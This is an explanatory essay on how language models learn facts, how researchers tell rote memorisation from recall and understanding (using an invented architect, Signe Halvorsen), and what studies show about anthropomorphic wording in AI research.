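# Human Terms for Language-Model Learning, and How to Tell Rote Memorisation from Understanding

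## How a fact is trained into a language model

A large language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible next word is in a piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers by repeating this calculation word after word. The calculation uses billions of adjustable numbers. During training, developers run the model over an enormous collection of text and adjust these numbers to correct its predictions. A trained model will name the author of *The Origin of Species* when a user asks, and researchers tend to describe this in anthropomorphic terms, meaning words that normally apply to people. They say the model "remembers", "knows" or "understands" the fact, or that it has "only memorised" it. These descriptions are hard to check without knowing what the model was trained on and which question it then answered.

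When a model is trained on the open internet, nobody can easily tell how it learned a famous fact. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, give the example of a model that correctly states Abraham Lincoln's birthplace. It may have drawn the answer from a biography in its training text, or the text may have contained that very question with its answer. Researchers therefore often test models on invented facts instead. The example used throughout is a made-up sentence: "Signe Halvorsen, architect of the Corvane Tower, was born in Lima." The architect and the tower are fictional, and because the name is Scandinavian, a model that guessed would be more likely to answer Oslo or Bergen than Lima.

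### Predicting the next token

Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). In English, a token often includes the space next to it. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them* gives a rule of thumb of four characters, or three quarters of an English word, per token. By that rule, the Halvorsen sentence is about sixteen tokens long.

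Given a sequence of tokens, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for", "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the program picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the calculation again.

Training uses the same probabilities, but now the right continuation is known, because it stands in the training text. The loss measures how badly the model did. For a single position it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, a formula that *Large Language Models* (2026), a chapter from an earlier draft of the same textbook, derives from the more general cross-entropy loss:

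loss = −log p(correct next token | all the tokens before it)

Suppose the model is given the Halvorsen sentence up to "was born in" and assigns "Lima" a probability of 0.0005. The loss at that position is 7.6, using natural logarithms. It would be 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.11 at 0.9. These probabilities are made up, but a real training run calculates the loss this way at every position in the text.

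Then comes the correction. The numbers inside the model are its weights, and there can be a great many of them: Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion. For each weight, the training program works out how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The full set of these slopes is the gradient. The program then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

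new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The learning rate, η, is a small number that keeps the steps short. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) set it to 0.00002 when they measured how much one such step on a passage lowers the loss on that passage. Ordinary training averages the loss over a batch of many passages before each step, so a step that included the Halvorsen sentence would also depend on unrelated text.

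The training step makes "Lima" more likely after one particular sequence of words by changing weights that also help predict everything else, rather than by adding the sentence to a list of facts. As a side effect, "Lima" may also become more likely after "Where was Signe Halvorsen born?", but the formula doesn't guarantee that it will or won't. A stored fact is therefore a change in the weights, caused by training text that states the fact, from which some method, however awkward, can recover it.

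### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they apply these steps to a vast amount of text, mostly snapshots of the web along with books and Wikipedia. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Jurafsky and Martin compare the process to a game in which a player guesses the next word of a hidden passage, hears the right answer and moves on to the following one. They adapted it from a game that the mathematician Claude Shannon devised around 1950, in which players guessed letters.

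Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of texts. If these are ordinary documents, such as legal or medical texts, the procedure is the same as in pretraining. In instruction tuning, a common type of fine-tuning, each text pairs a request with a good response, and the program computes the loss only on the response. Commercial models then go through more stages of training, which reward answers that people prefer and answers that pass a program's check. To teach a model the Halvorsen fact, a researcher could add the sentence to the pretraining text or fine-tune a finished model on it.

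*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of each encounter with a fact. The researchers took partly trained versions of OLMo, a model with public training data, and resumed pretraining with invented passages mixed in, including one about the fortieth government of Mars. In one version of the experiment, the model was trained on the same passage ten times, once every 100 training steps. Each time, the probability it assigned to the passage's key phrases jumped, then fell as training continued on other text. The gains accumulated because each repetition came before the previous gain had completely faded. The jump was largest for the exact sentence from the passage, smaller for a paraphrase, and smallest for a sentence that combined several of the passage's statements. Chang and colleagues suggest that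 models do badly on obscure facts because those facts appear too rarely for the gains to accumulate.

### In the weights or in the prompt

A model can also give the right birthplace without any training on it. If a user pastes the Halvorsen sentence into a chat and then asks where Halvorsen was born, nearly any current model will reply "Lima". The pasted text is part of the prompt, which is the text the model continues, and reading a prompt does not change the model's weights. Jurafsky and Martin point out that whatever the model picked up this way is gone when the conversation ends.

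Search tools also work through the prompt. The model outputs a search command, another program runs it, and the results are added to the prompt. An answer from a search can look exactly like one from the weights.

Anyone testing for a stored fact therefore needs a fresh conversation with no documents in it and the search tool switched off. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a set of 1,000 short factual questions, is meant to be run this way. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports separate scores for questions answered from the weights alone and questions answered with a search tool. From the weights alone, GPT-4.1 got 51.5% right and GPT-5 mini only 16.0%. With search, the two were about level, at 64.6% and 67.9%. The question sets differ, so the scores do not show how much search adds for any given fact. But a claim that one of these models "knows more" than the other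 means little without the test conditions.

### Six questions about Signe Halvorsen

Suppose a researcher has fine-tuned a model on the Halvorsen sentence and wants to find out what the training achieved. Here are some questions that could test this.

| Kind of question | Wording | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion of the exact sentence | "Signe Halvorsen, architect of the Corvane Tower, was born in" | Lima |
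| Paraphrased question | "What is the birthplace of the architect Signe Halvorsen?" | Lima |
| Reversed question | "Who designed the Corvane Tower?" | Signe Halvorsen |
| Two-step question | "In which country was Signe Halvorsen born?" | Peru |
| Application | "What language is probably on Signe Halvorsen's birth certificate?" | Spanish |
| Control question | "Where was Maren Tveit, architect of the Osmund Bridge, born?" | None; "Lima" is a warning sign |

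The reversed question gives the second item of a trained statement and asks for the first. It uses the tower because "Who was born in Lima?" has millions of right answers. The two-step question needs a second fact, that Lima is in Peru, which the model must have learned in pretraining. The application question is a stronger test because it mentions neither a city nor a country, and a guess from the name alone would give the answer "Norwegian".

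The control question is about Tveit, another invented architect, whom the training text never mentions. Fine-tuning on a sentence that ends in "was born in Lima" may make the model more likely to answer "Lima" for any architect. If the model also places Tveit in Lima, its right answer about Halvorsen is weak evidence that it learned where Halvorsen was born. For the same reason, the researcher should hold out the five questions that follow the completion, which means keeping them out of the training text.

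We can use these questions to define three loosely used terms. Recall is giving a trained fact when asked for it directly, in any wording. Use of a fact is giving an answer that depends on the fact but does not merely restate it, as "Peru" and "Spanish" do. Rote memorisation is learning that lets a model reproduce a fact only in the wording of the training text, or close to it. A model that completes the sentence but fails the paraphrased question fits the definition of rote memorisation. A correct completion alone is consistent with both rote memorisation and recall.

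*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses different definitions. It tests models on facts from Wikipedia and counts a fact as "encoded" if the model can produce it in at least one of two tasks that supply the original surrounding text. It counts the fact as "known" only if more than half of the model's gradable answers are right on each of four further questions, two in the trained direction and two reversed. Under these rules GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encode 95 to 98% of the facts, but cannot recall 25 to 33% of them without first writing out intermediate reasoning.

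### Three senses of "memorise"

"Memorise" causes more confusion than any other word here, because machine-learning papers use it for at least three achievements.

In its oldest use, "memorised" refers to fit, so a model has memorised its training examples if it predicts them very well. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) loosely describes memorisation as training that leads a model to place unusually high probability on specific sequences from its training data. A good fit may not show in the output. If the probability of "Lima" rises from 0.0005 to 0.2, the loss at that position falls sharply, from 7.6 to 1.6. But if "Oslo" has a probability of 0.3, a model that always outputs the most likely token will still output "Oslo".

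People who worry about privacy or copyright usually mean word-for-word reproduction by "memorisation". *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) distinguishes several versions of this. "Eidetic" memorisation requires only that some prompt makes the model output a training passage exactly. "Discoverable" memorisation requires that the model, given the true beginning of a training passage, continues it exactly. Borkar and colleagues test for the second version by supplying 50 tokens and checking whether the model's next 50 match the original. After they fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, a small research model, for one pass over a million passages, it could reproduce only 0.015% of the passages from a web collection and 4.6% of those from a collection of company emails. These figures exclude passages that the model could already complete before fine-tuning.

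The Halvorsen sentence is too short for that test. A tester would have to supply everything up to "was born in" and check the next word, which would be the same whether the model was copying the sentence or giving the fact.

In the last sense, a model has memorised a fact if it can state the content without repeating the original wording. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) calls this factual memorisation. The researchers train models on documents about invented events, then ask them questions whose answers appear only in those documents.

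Kirchenbauer and colleagues observe that models very often learn facts from documents they cannot reproduce verbatim. But when invented documents made up half or all of the text in each training step, the models appeared only to memorise them verbatim, so the team cut the share to 5%. In the Halvorsen example, one model can say in its own words that the architect of the Corvane Tower comes from Lima but cannot reproduce the article that said so, while another can recite the article but cannot answer a plain question about it.

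Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, report the most extreme results for that second kind of failure. They fine-tuned a small model on sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y" about imaginary countries. The model then completed "The capital of X is" correctly for 99.5% of the countries they tested, but "- Capital of X:" for none of them, even after four times as much training. It also completed "I know that the capital of X is" almost every time, so it did not need the exact training string. This still counts as rote memorisation, because the words just before the answer are the same as in training.

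So "the model memorised the fact" could be true of all these models or false of most of them, depending on what "memorised" means. The word is also a human term, just as "understands" is, though it is sometimes taken for a sober, mechanical alternative. Allen-Zhu and Li introduce it with the example of a person who reads a biography of Lincoln and later answers questions about it, and Calderon and colleagues say in a footnote that they use "encoding" and "recall" by analogy to human memory. Researchers have reasons to borrow such words, but calling Halvorsen's birthplace "memorised" is not enough to establish which of the six questions the model would answer correctly.

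## Why researchers use human terms, and what studies of the wording show

The simplest reason researchers use human terms is that they are short. "The model knows where Signe Halvorsen was born" takes eight words. To put this literally, a researcher would have to write that training changed the model's weights so that "Lima" became a probable answer to any of several differently worded questions about the architect's birthplace. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) notes that people also talk this way about much simpler devices, saying that a watch "doesn't realise" the clocks have changed or that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park.

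Many of the words are also older than language models. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2026) trace the use of human terms to the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. Its organisers wanted machines to solve problems "now reserved for humans". Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024) point out in *ANTHROSCORE* that researchers have for decades called the part of language processing that deals with meaning "natural language understanding". "Learns" is likewise the ordinary technical term for what a model does, and avoiding it would take more explaining than using it.

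Comparisons with people have also been useful in practice. Ibrahim and Cheng think the field relies on them too much, but credit them with two very successful techniques, instruction tuning and chain-of-thought prompting. In the second, the user gets better answers to hard problems by telling the model to work step by step. The human analogy may still be the wrong explanation for why these techniques work. Ibrahim and Cheng cite the suggestion that "think step by step" helps because it steers the model towards the kind of training text that contains worked solutions. They also cite experiments in which models trained without any instructions did about as well on various tasks as instruction-tuned ones.

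### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a more principled defence of describing machines in human terms. Taking what he called the intentional stance means predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) retell his example of a chess program in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. A player does better to suppose that the program "wants" to protect its queen than to work through its code. Supposing this does not commit the player to any view about what goes on inside the machine.

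On this account the human description is a tool for prediction, so one can check whether it predicts well. A person who knows where Halvorsen was born can usually say so however the question is put. If a model "knows" it in the same sense, it should complete the training sentence and also answer the paraphrased question. Sometimes that prediction fails badly. The small model that Jang, Kim and Lee trained on imaginary capitals could complete some sentence patterns but not others. Anyone who said it "knew" the capitals would have expected the wrong behaviour, so the word is a poor choice for that model even as shorthand, whatever one thinks about machine minds.

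### Three objections

In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained about programmers who named a loop in their program UNDERSTAND. The name doesn't change how the loop runs, but it makes the programmer feel that the program understands something. McDermott called such labels "wishful mnemonics". Freire and colleagues take this account from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who sees the same problem in current talk of AI that "thinks".

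McDermott described a programmer who chose the name UNDERSTAND, but the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra worried that his whole profession no longer noticed it was choosing human terms. In 1985 he wrote that anthropomorphism was "so pervasive that many of my colleagues don't realize how pernicious it is". As Ibrahim and Cheng summarise him, human terms cause trouble when people lose control of the associations that come with them.

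Shanahan is more permissive than either. He thinks the shorthand does no harm as long as everyone takes it as shorthand, as everyone does when talking about a watch. But people can tell a language model, unlike a watch, to "think step by step" and get a better answer. After a few experiences like this, it is hard to remember that "thinks" was only a manner of speaking.

In Shanahan's main example, Alice asks her friend Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, and he says Burundi. She then asks a chatbot and gets the same answer. Shanahan doesn't object if she says that both of them "knew". But Bob understands that Alice wants to find something out, and he could check his answer on a map or be persuaded that it was wrong. The language model calculates which words are likely to come next. Shanahan accepts saying that a model "encodes", "stores" or "contains" knowledge, because people say the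 same of an encyclopedia without supposing that it believes anything. He also praises a group of researchers for calling the information behind a model's factual statements "factual associations".

Shanahan's argument is strongest for what he calls the bare-bones model, the trained network with nothing attached. He wrote it in 2022 and revised it in early 2023, but today's chatbots routinely run searches before they answer. He grants that the intentional stance becomes more compelling for a whole system that consults outside sources and corrects itself, though he still urges caution. Philosophers disagree about whether any such system could understand a fact in the full sense, and his advice about wording does not depend on the answer.

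### Measuring human framing with pronouns

All three objections assume that human terms are common in research. Cheng and colleagues set out to measure this without drawing up a list of suspect words. They used a feature of English instead: "he" and "she" normally refer to people, and "it" to things. Their program, AnthroScore, takes a sentence about a piece of technology and blanks out the technology. It then uses RoBERTa, a small language model trained to fill gaps in text, to calculate which pronouns would fit the gap:

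A = log (probability of "he", "she", "him" or "her" / probability of "it" or "its")

With "The model" blanked out, the sentence "The model remembers Halvorsen's birthplace" becomes "____ remembers Halvorsen's birthplace." If RoBERTa gives the human pronouns a combined probability of 0.60 and "it" a probability of 0.03, the ratio is 20, and the score is the natural logarithm of that ratio, 3.0. For "We fine-tuned ____ on one sentence", the probabilities might be 0.02 for the human pronouns and 0.40 for "it", which gives a score of −3.0. A score of zero means that the two kinds of pronoun are equally likely.

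These probabilities are made up, but the second score is typical of academic prose. In a random sample of 300 sentences, the average was −3.28, which corresponds to "it" being about 27 times as likely as a human pronoun. So most sentences about technology in these papers do not read as if they were about a person.

To check the scores, two members of the team labelled 400 sentences by hand without knowing how each had been scored. On the random sample, they agreed only moderately at first, with a kappa of 0.40 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). After discussing their disagreements and relabelling the sentences, they reached 0.87. The sentences they marked as anthropomorphic were significantly more likely to have above-average scores.

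They had disagreed about "learn", among other words, and decided that a model which "learns" patterns from data should not count as anthropomorphised, since such programs are designed to find patterns. Yet "learn" is among the verbs most typical of high-scoring sentences, so AnthroScore gives high scores to some sentences that its own developers would not count as anthropomorphic. It also does not distinguish between asserting and denying a human quality. Cheng and colleagues' high-scoring examples include a sentence saying that large language models "don't actually think".

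The team applied the measure to the abstracts of about 602,000 papers in computer science and statistics from 2007 to 2023, and to about 55,000 from the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main body for research on language processing. Average scores rose over time in both collections, and papers about language models scored higher than others. Part of the rise comes from a change in what people study. Of the ten largest categories in the bigger collection, only machine learning papers became more anthropomorphic over time, and they also became more numerous.

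Cheng and colleagues also checked fourteen verbs of thinking, including "know", "believe", "remember" and "forget". Only "understand" was significantly more common in sentences with high AnthroScores. "Know", "assume" and "mean" were more common in low-scoring sentences, perhaps because abstracts often describe what the researchers know or assume. Searching for mental verbs will therefore find a different set of sentences from the ones AnthroScore flags.

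### A rise that is clearer than its size

Ibrahim and Cheng count an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one sentence scores above zero, which means that a human pronoun would fit the gap better than "it". The share of ACL abstracts that met this test rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. Rates were highest in work on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside models), ethics and dialogue systems, and lowest in older specialities such as syntax. The verbs they found to mark high-scoring sentences include "memorize" as well as "learn", "understand" and "hallucinate".

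They also analysed 158,847 computer-science papers posted on the preprint site arXiv in 2023 and 2024, but the published figures are inconsistent. According to the text, the share of anthropomorphic abstracts rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024, and from just over 40% to 48% among papers that mention large language models. All four figures are too high for the graph of these results, whose axis runs from 12% to 30%. The graph may count only abstracts with more than one anthropomorphic sentence, as its caption suggests, which would be a smaller group. But the same caption covers the graph of ACL abstracts, which matches the text.

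The lower percentages are easier to believe because Cheng and colleagues had found more human framing in ACL papers than in other areas of research. It would be odd if 11% of ACL abstracts were anthropomorphic in 2022 and 34% of computer-science abstracts were the following January, although the two collections were filtered somewhat differently. The text and the graph both show an increase, so citing the increase is safer than citing either set of percentages.

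### Counting by hand

For *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, Shardlow and Przybyła (2022) themselves read the first 100 abstracts from the ACL's 2022 annual meeting. Of the 81 that dealt with language models, 32 (40%) used human terms. That is more than three times the share that Ibrahim and Cheng's program found in ACL abstracts from the same year. The samples differ, since the ACL archive covers many other meetings and topics, and Shardlow and Przybyła also used a broader definition. They objected to saying that a model "solves" a problem or "uses" a technique, arguing that the researcher does these things. They acknowledge that one of them made the judgements and that other readers might disagree.

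Their more useful contribution is a scale with three grades. "We trained the model" is not anthropomorphic. "The model learnt the data structure during training" is ambiguous because it describes the process correctly, but an outsider could take it to mean something human. "We taught the model how to understand and predict new information" is explicitly anthropomorphic, and they consider it wrong. Most of the disputed wording belongs in the middle grade.

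This may be one reason why the counting is hard to automate. In *Learn, Achieve, Predict, Propose, Forget, Suffer*, Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025) compared the wording of sentences about language models with labels that people had given them. Sentences containing "learn", "achieve", "predict" or even "can" were more likely to be labelled anthropomorphic. The team then trained a program to spot anthropomorphic sentences. It reached an F1 score of 0.564, where 1 is perfect and both missed sentences and false alarms lower the score. So the people who labelled these sentences tended to treat "learn" as a human term, while the two who checked AnthroScore had agreed not to count its usual technical sense as anthropomorphic. The percentage of papers classed as anthropomorphic depends heavily on such decisions.

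By contrast, Draisey (2026), in *Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems*, reports that a study of news writing found AI paired with mental verbs less often than the researchers had expected. Jeanine Aune and Jo Mackiewicz of Iowa State University and two colleagues searched a database of more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries for "AI" or "ChatGPT" together with verbs such as "learns", "means", "needs" and "knows". Some of the pairings they found did not humanise AI when read in context, since something can "need" electricity without having a mind.

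This seems to clash with another result from Cheng and colleagues, who scored about 13,700 news headlines and opening lines that cited research papers and found them more anthropomorphic than the papers' abstracts. But the verbs that marked the high-scoring sentences were "say", "hire", "beat", "encounter" and "fool", and a search for verbs of thinking would find hardly any of those. Both results can be right if journalists more often present AI as a character that acts than as one that thinks. As Mackiewicz points out, news also passes through editors who follow style guides, so the wording on social media may differ.

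### Whether the wording misleads readers

Word counts do not show that anyone was misled. An expert who reads that a model "understands" a question may form no false belief, and a newcomer may overrate a model that researchers described carefully. Shardlow and Przybyła discuss an example of overrating despite careful wording. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine suggested that LaMDA, the company's chatbot model, was sentient. The paper that introduced LaMDA used mostly neutral wording, and Lemoine said that his opinion rested on his religious beliefs, so his case is poor evidence that researchers' vocabulary misleads people.

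In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested whether describing a product in human terms makes people trust it more. They showed 954 people short descriptions of invented products in pairs, such as two personal assistants or two legal advice systems. In each pair, one product, chosen at random by computer, was described in human terms and the other in plain terms. Participants then picked the product they would sooner trust for their own use, or the one they thought would give its users better output. In the first of the two studies, they answered both questions. If human wording increased trust, a product should have been picked more often when it was described in human terms.

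Overall, describing a product in human terms made no significant difference to participants' choices. On the question about their own use, they chose the product described in human terms 2,544 times (51%) and the plainly described one 2,441 times (49%). The result was almost the same on the question about better output. People who rated their computer skills as high responded no differently from the rest. With nearly 5,000 choices on each question, a large average effect would very likely have shown up.

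There were some exceptions. In the first study, participants chose descriptions of a product as something that knows or decides 56.5% of the time when asked about personal trust. These descriptions were of recommendation systems and personal assistants. In the second study, the researchers used this wording for tutoring and shopping apps instead, and the advantage disappeared. Personal assistants again did better when described in human terms, although the descriptions used a different kind of human wording. This suggests that the type of product mattered, rather than the verbs of thinking. With so many separate comparisons, a few would also have come out significant by chance.

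The participants' comments suggest that plain wording can mislead people too, since two participants mistook a change in wording for a change in technology. One read a description that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "automatic pattern matching" and wrote of the product, "I'd trust it more than any AI." The other preferred a system because it "doesn't use neural networks", after reading a version in which the team had changed "neural networks" to "weighted networks".

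The experiment's design limits what it can show. Participants had to choose one of two products, even if they trusted neither. The products were imaginary, and participants judged them from descriptions of fewer than 80 words without seeing any output. The question was also about trust, which is different from what people believe a system can do. Someone might distrust a legal adviser and still overestimate how much law it has stored.

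Freire and colleagues describe a preregistered study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, in which people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to take its advice. Crediting it with consciousness was not associated with taking its advice. These findings are correlational, so good experiences with ChatGPT could explain both the high opinion of it and the willingness to take its advice. Freire and colleagues also cite Petersen and Almor, who found that describing an AI system as an agent or as an instrument changed how people divided the blame between the system and its makers when it caused harm. The null result on trust therefore does not mean that wording never affects judgement.

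In a more direct test, some readers would see the sentence "The model remembers where Halvorsen was born" and others would see "The model completed the sentence with 'Lima'". Both groups would then predict how the model does on the paraphrased question, the two-step question and the control question. If only the first group expected more right answers than the model gave, the word "remembers" would have measurably misled them.

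### Replacing the words or keeping them

Several researchers would rather change the vocabulary than wait for such evidence. Inie and colleagues, including the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of how companies describe AI, avoid the term "AI". They argue that discussion becomes clearer when people talk about automating particular tasks. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the ACL ask authors to disclose what they did to limit misleading anthropomorphism, or have reviewers consider it. Here are some of the proposed substitutes.

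| Usual wording | Suggested wording | Source |
|---|---|---|
| "artificial intelligence" | "probabilistic automation" | Inie and colleagues |
| "The model struggles with" a task | "The model's performance is poor" on it | Cheng and colleagues |
| "The AI system knows the answer" | "The AI system's output contains that answer" | Freire and colleagues |
| A model's "reasoning traces" or "thoughts" | "Intermediate computations" | Kambhampati and colleagues, cited by Freire and colleagues |

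The suggestion about performance is easy to adopt and loses nothing, but the others have drawbacks. "The output contains that answer" is true of a model that has stored Halvorsen's birthplace, of one that has just found it with a search tool, and of one that says "Lima" for every architect. The phrase is safer than "knows" because it claims less, but readers learn very little from it about what the training achieved. The steps that a model writes out on the way to an answer are text, and the computation happens in its layers. Calling those steps "intermediate computations" suggests that they describe the computation faithfully, and Freire and colleagues themselves warn that they may not.

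New metaphors have similar problems. Critics of "hallucination", the usual word for a model's false statements, object that it implies a perceiving mind that has lost touch with reality. Their proposed replacements include "mirage", "confabulation" and "bullshit". The last two describe things people do, and Freire and colleagues concede that all three carry their own assumptions.

Mackiewicz, who helped run the study of news writing, thinks strict rules about permitted words are a mistake because, as Draisey reports, the same pairing of words can mean different things to different readers. "AI learns" suggests a pupil to some people and a routine technical process to others. She advises writers to consider their readers. Aune is more inclined to change her own wording and likes to say "output text", partly because some of their students have begun to call ChatGPT "he".

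Ibrahim and Cheng want to keep both ways of speaking. They accept that human terms help explain complicated systems and communicate with people outside the field, and that some human framing may be unavoidable when a model is trained on human writing. They are more concerned about assumptions that would remain even if the vocabulary changed. One is that tests designed for people are good tests for models. They cite research by McCoy and colleagues showing that a model's success can depend on how common a task is in its training data and on how the prompt is worded. An examiner who thinks of the model as a student may ask each question once, in one form, and never find this out, even if they call the result "output" instead of "knowledge".

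Their position is more convincing on the evidence so far. None of these studies has shown that substitute terms give readers a more accurate idea of what a model can do, and a few of Inie's participants came away with a less accurate one. McDermott's and Shanahan's objections still apply to any writer who uses "knows" or "understands" in place of a test result. Freire and colleagues, who favour more cautious language overall, accept mental terms as shorthand when the writer makes their scope explicit. "The model knows where Halvorsen was born" would be acceptable if the writer then explained that the model answered "Lima" to twenty differently worded questions, with the search tool off and no documents in the prompt, and did not answer "Lima" for Maren Tveit.

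## What a correct answer does and does not show

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on the Halvorsen sentence, then asks it for the architect's birthplace in a fresh conversation with the search tool off. The model answers "Lima", and she writes in her paper that the model remembered where Halvorsen was born. Most readers will take this to mean that the model connected the question to the stored fact. That is a conclusion, and it needs five premises:

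1. The training text stated the fact.
2. The model gave the right answer.
3. The question was too unlike the training text for copying to suffice.
4. Guessing would not have produced the answer.
5. The answer depended on the stored fact.

To say that the model "understands" the fact takes one more:

6. The model also uses the fact in other inferences, such as working out that Halvorsen was born in Peru.

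The researcher has checked (1) and (2), and her sentence covers only those. Readers also assume (3), (4) and (5), because these are normally true when a person remembers something. For example, someone who can say where a colleague was born has rarely memorised a sentence about it or guessed from the surname.

A model may produce a correct answer by copying or guessing. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two ways a model can be right for the wrong reasons. Its training text may have included the test questions or something very similar, or the model may rely on a shallow statistical pattern that happens to correlate with the right answers. Premise (3) is meant to exclude the first possibility and premise (4) the second.

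### If Halvorsen came from Bergen

If the training sentence instead said that Halvorsen was born in Bergen, a correct answer to the same question would be much weaker evidence that the model had learned from the sentence. A model that had never seen it might well answer "Bergen" because the name is Norwegian.

A little arithmetic shows how much less:

odds after the answer = odds before × (chance of the answer if the model stored the fact / chance of the answer if it did not)

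Suppose the odds that a model has stored a fact start out even, and that a model which has stored it answers correctly 90% of the time. If the answer is "Lima" and a model without the fact would say it once in 500 tries, a correct answer raises the odds to 450 to 1. If the answer is "Bergen" and a model without the fact would say it in 30% of tries, the odds rise only to 3 to 1, which leaves a one in four chance that the model was guessing. These figures are made up, but with any realistic ones, a correct answer would be stronger evidence when it is harder to guess.

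Rephrasing the question does little to rule out a guess. A model that guesses from the name will answer "Bergen" each time, so ten correct answers may all come from the same guess.

Even "Lima" is strong evidence only if the model under test has a low guessing rate, which control questions like the one about Maren Tveit measure. If the fine-tuned model answers "Lima" for 60 of 100 invented architects the text never mentioned, the right answer about Halvorsen multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of 450.

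The model trained on "Bergen" may still have stored the fact and used it, rather than guessed. In that case (5) is true, but the test was too easy to show it. Ruling out a guess is also not enough to show that a model used a stored fact. Nobody could have guessed "Lima", but if the researcher forgot to switch off the search tool, the answer may have come from a web page.

### Copying, matching and depending on a fact

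Premise (3) is hard to make exact, because models can match texts that have very few words in common. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most content words in various texts with random nonsense and asked models to translate the result into English. They also replaced most of the first stanza of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky" with the word BLANK, leaving little but words like "and", "the" and "were", and models still identified the poem.

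The result was more mixed for a sports article that ESPN had published on the day of the test, too late to be in any training text. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly turned "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" into "88 receptions for 884 yards", but it named the teams as the Giants and the Eagles instead of the Steelers and the Dolphins. The model recovered wording one would expect in any American football report, but not the team names, which were specific to this one.

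So a correct answer to a paraphrased question is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that the model does not need the exact training string, but not how much the wording could change before the model failed. Premise (3) is therefore a matter of degree, and researchers should say how the question differed from the training text instead of just calling it new. The football example suggests that an arbitrary detail, such as a Norwegian-sounding architect's birth in Lima, makes a better test than a typical one. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas consider "pattern matching" a key ingredient of intelligence and do not use the term as a put-down.

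Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, points out that most models can memorise only a small fraction of their training text, so they need some other way to predict the rest. This is a good argument against the view that models only recite, but it doesn't settle the Halvorsen case, since any model can memorise one short sentence.

Premise (5) concerns the cause of the answer. One way to make this precise is to suppose the training sentence had ended in "Quito", with everything else unchanged. If the answer depended on the stored fact, the model would have output "Quito", whereas a model that guesses from the name would have given the same answer as before. But a model that gives the trained city for every architect would also have switched to "Quito", so this test works only together with the control question.

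Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) uses a related distinction from the philosopher Martin Davies. A system merely conforms to a rule if its answers are the ones the rule would give. It has tacit knowledge of the rule if those answers are caused by an internal structure that an observer can describe as representing the rule. Her example is a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. It may conform both to the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and to the rule that slitted pupils do. Testing it on a picture of a dog with slitted pupils would distinguish the two rules, but the result would still only describe what the network does.

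In the same way, a model that answers "Lima" conforms to both "Halvorsen was born in Lima" and "architects are born in Lima". The question about Tveit distinguishes between the two. To find out what causes the answer, researchers have to intervene, for instance by changing the training sentence or the model's weights. Budding thinks there is convincing but preliminary evidence that some language models have tacit knowledge of facts. She also notes that philosophers disagree about whether to call it knowledge, because knowing the capital of France seems to require some idea of what France and a capital are.

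### Accounts of understanding

Premise (6) is only one way to say what understanding adds. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, divide the existing views into two families. On ability-based accounts, to understand something is to be able to do certain things, such as answer questions about it or make predictions. On model-based accounts, it is to have the right things inside, such as a representation of how the parts of a subject depend on each other. ("Model" here means an inner model of the subject, and not a language model.)

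They compare the two families with a pair of imaginary systems that predict how far an object will fall in a given time. LOOK-UP contains a table of measured distances for particular times, and returns the entry for the time it receives. EQUATION calculates the distance from a law of physics:

d = 0.5 × g × t²

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared, and t is the time in seconds. For two seconds, the formula gives 19.6 metres. The formula leaves out air resistance, so EQUATION is sometimes wrong on questions for which LOOK-UP has a real measurement. On the same test, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION gets 76%.

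Chen and colleagues then imagine two scientists who agree on all of this. Dr Benchmark thinks a test score is at least part of what understanding is, and so concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Dr Decode treats the score as indirect evidence of understanding and thinks EQUATION understands better, because it contains the relationship between time and distance. Further testing would not settle their dispute, because they disagree about how test results relate to understanding.

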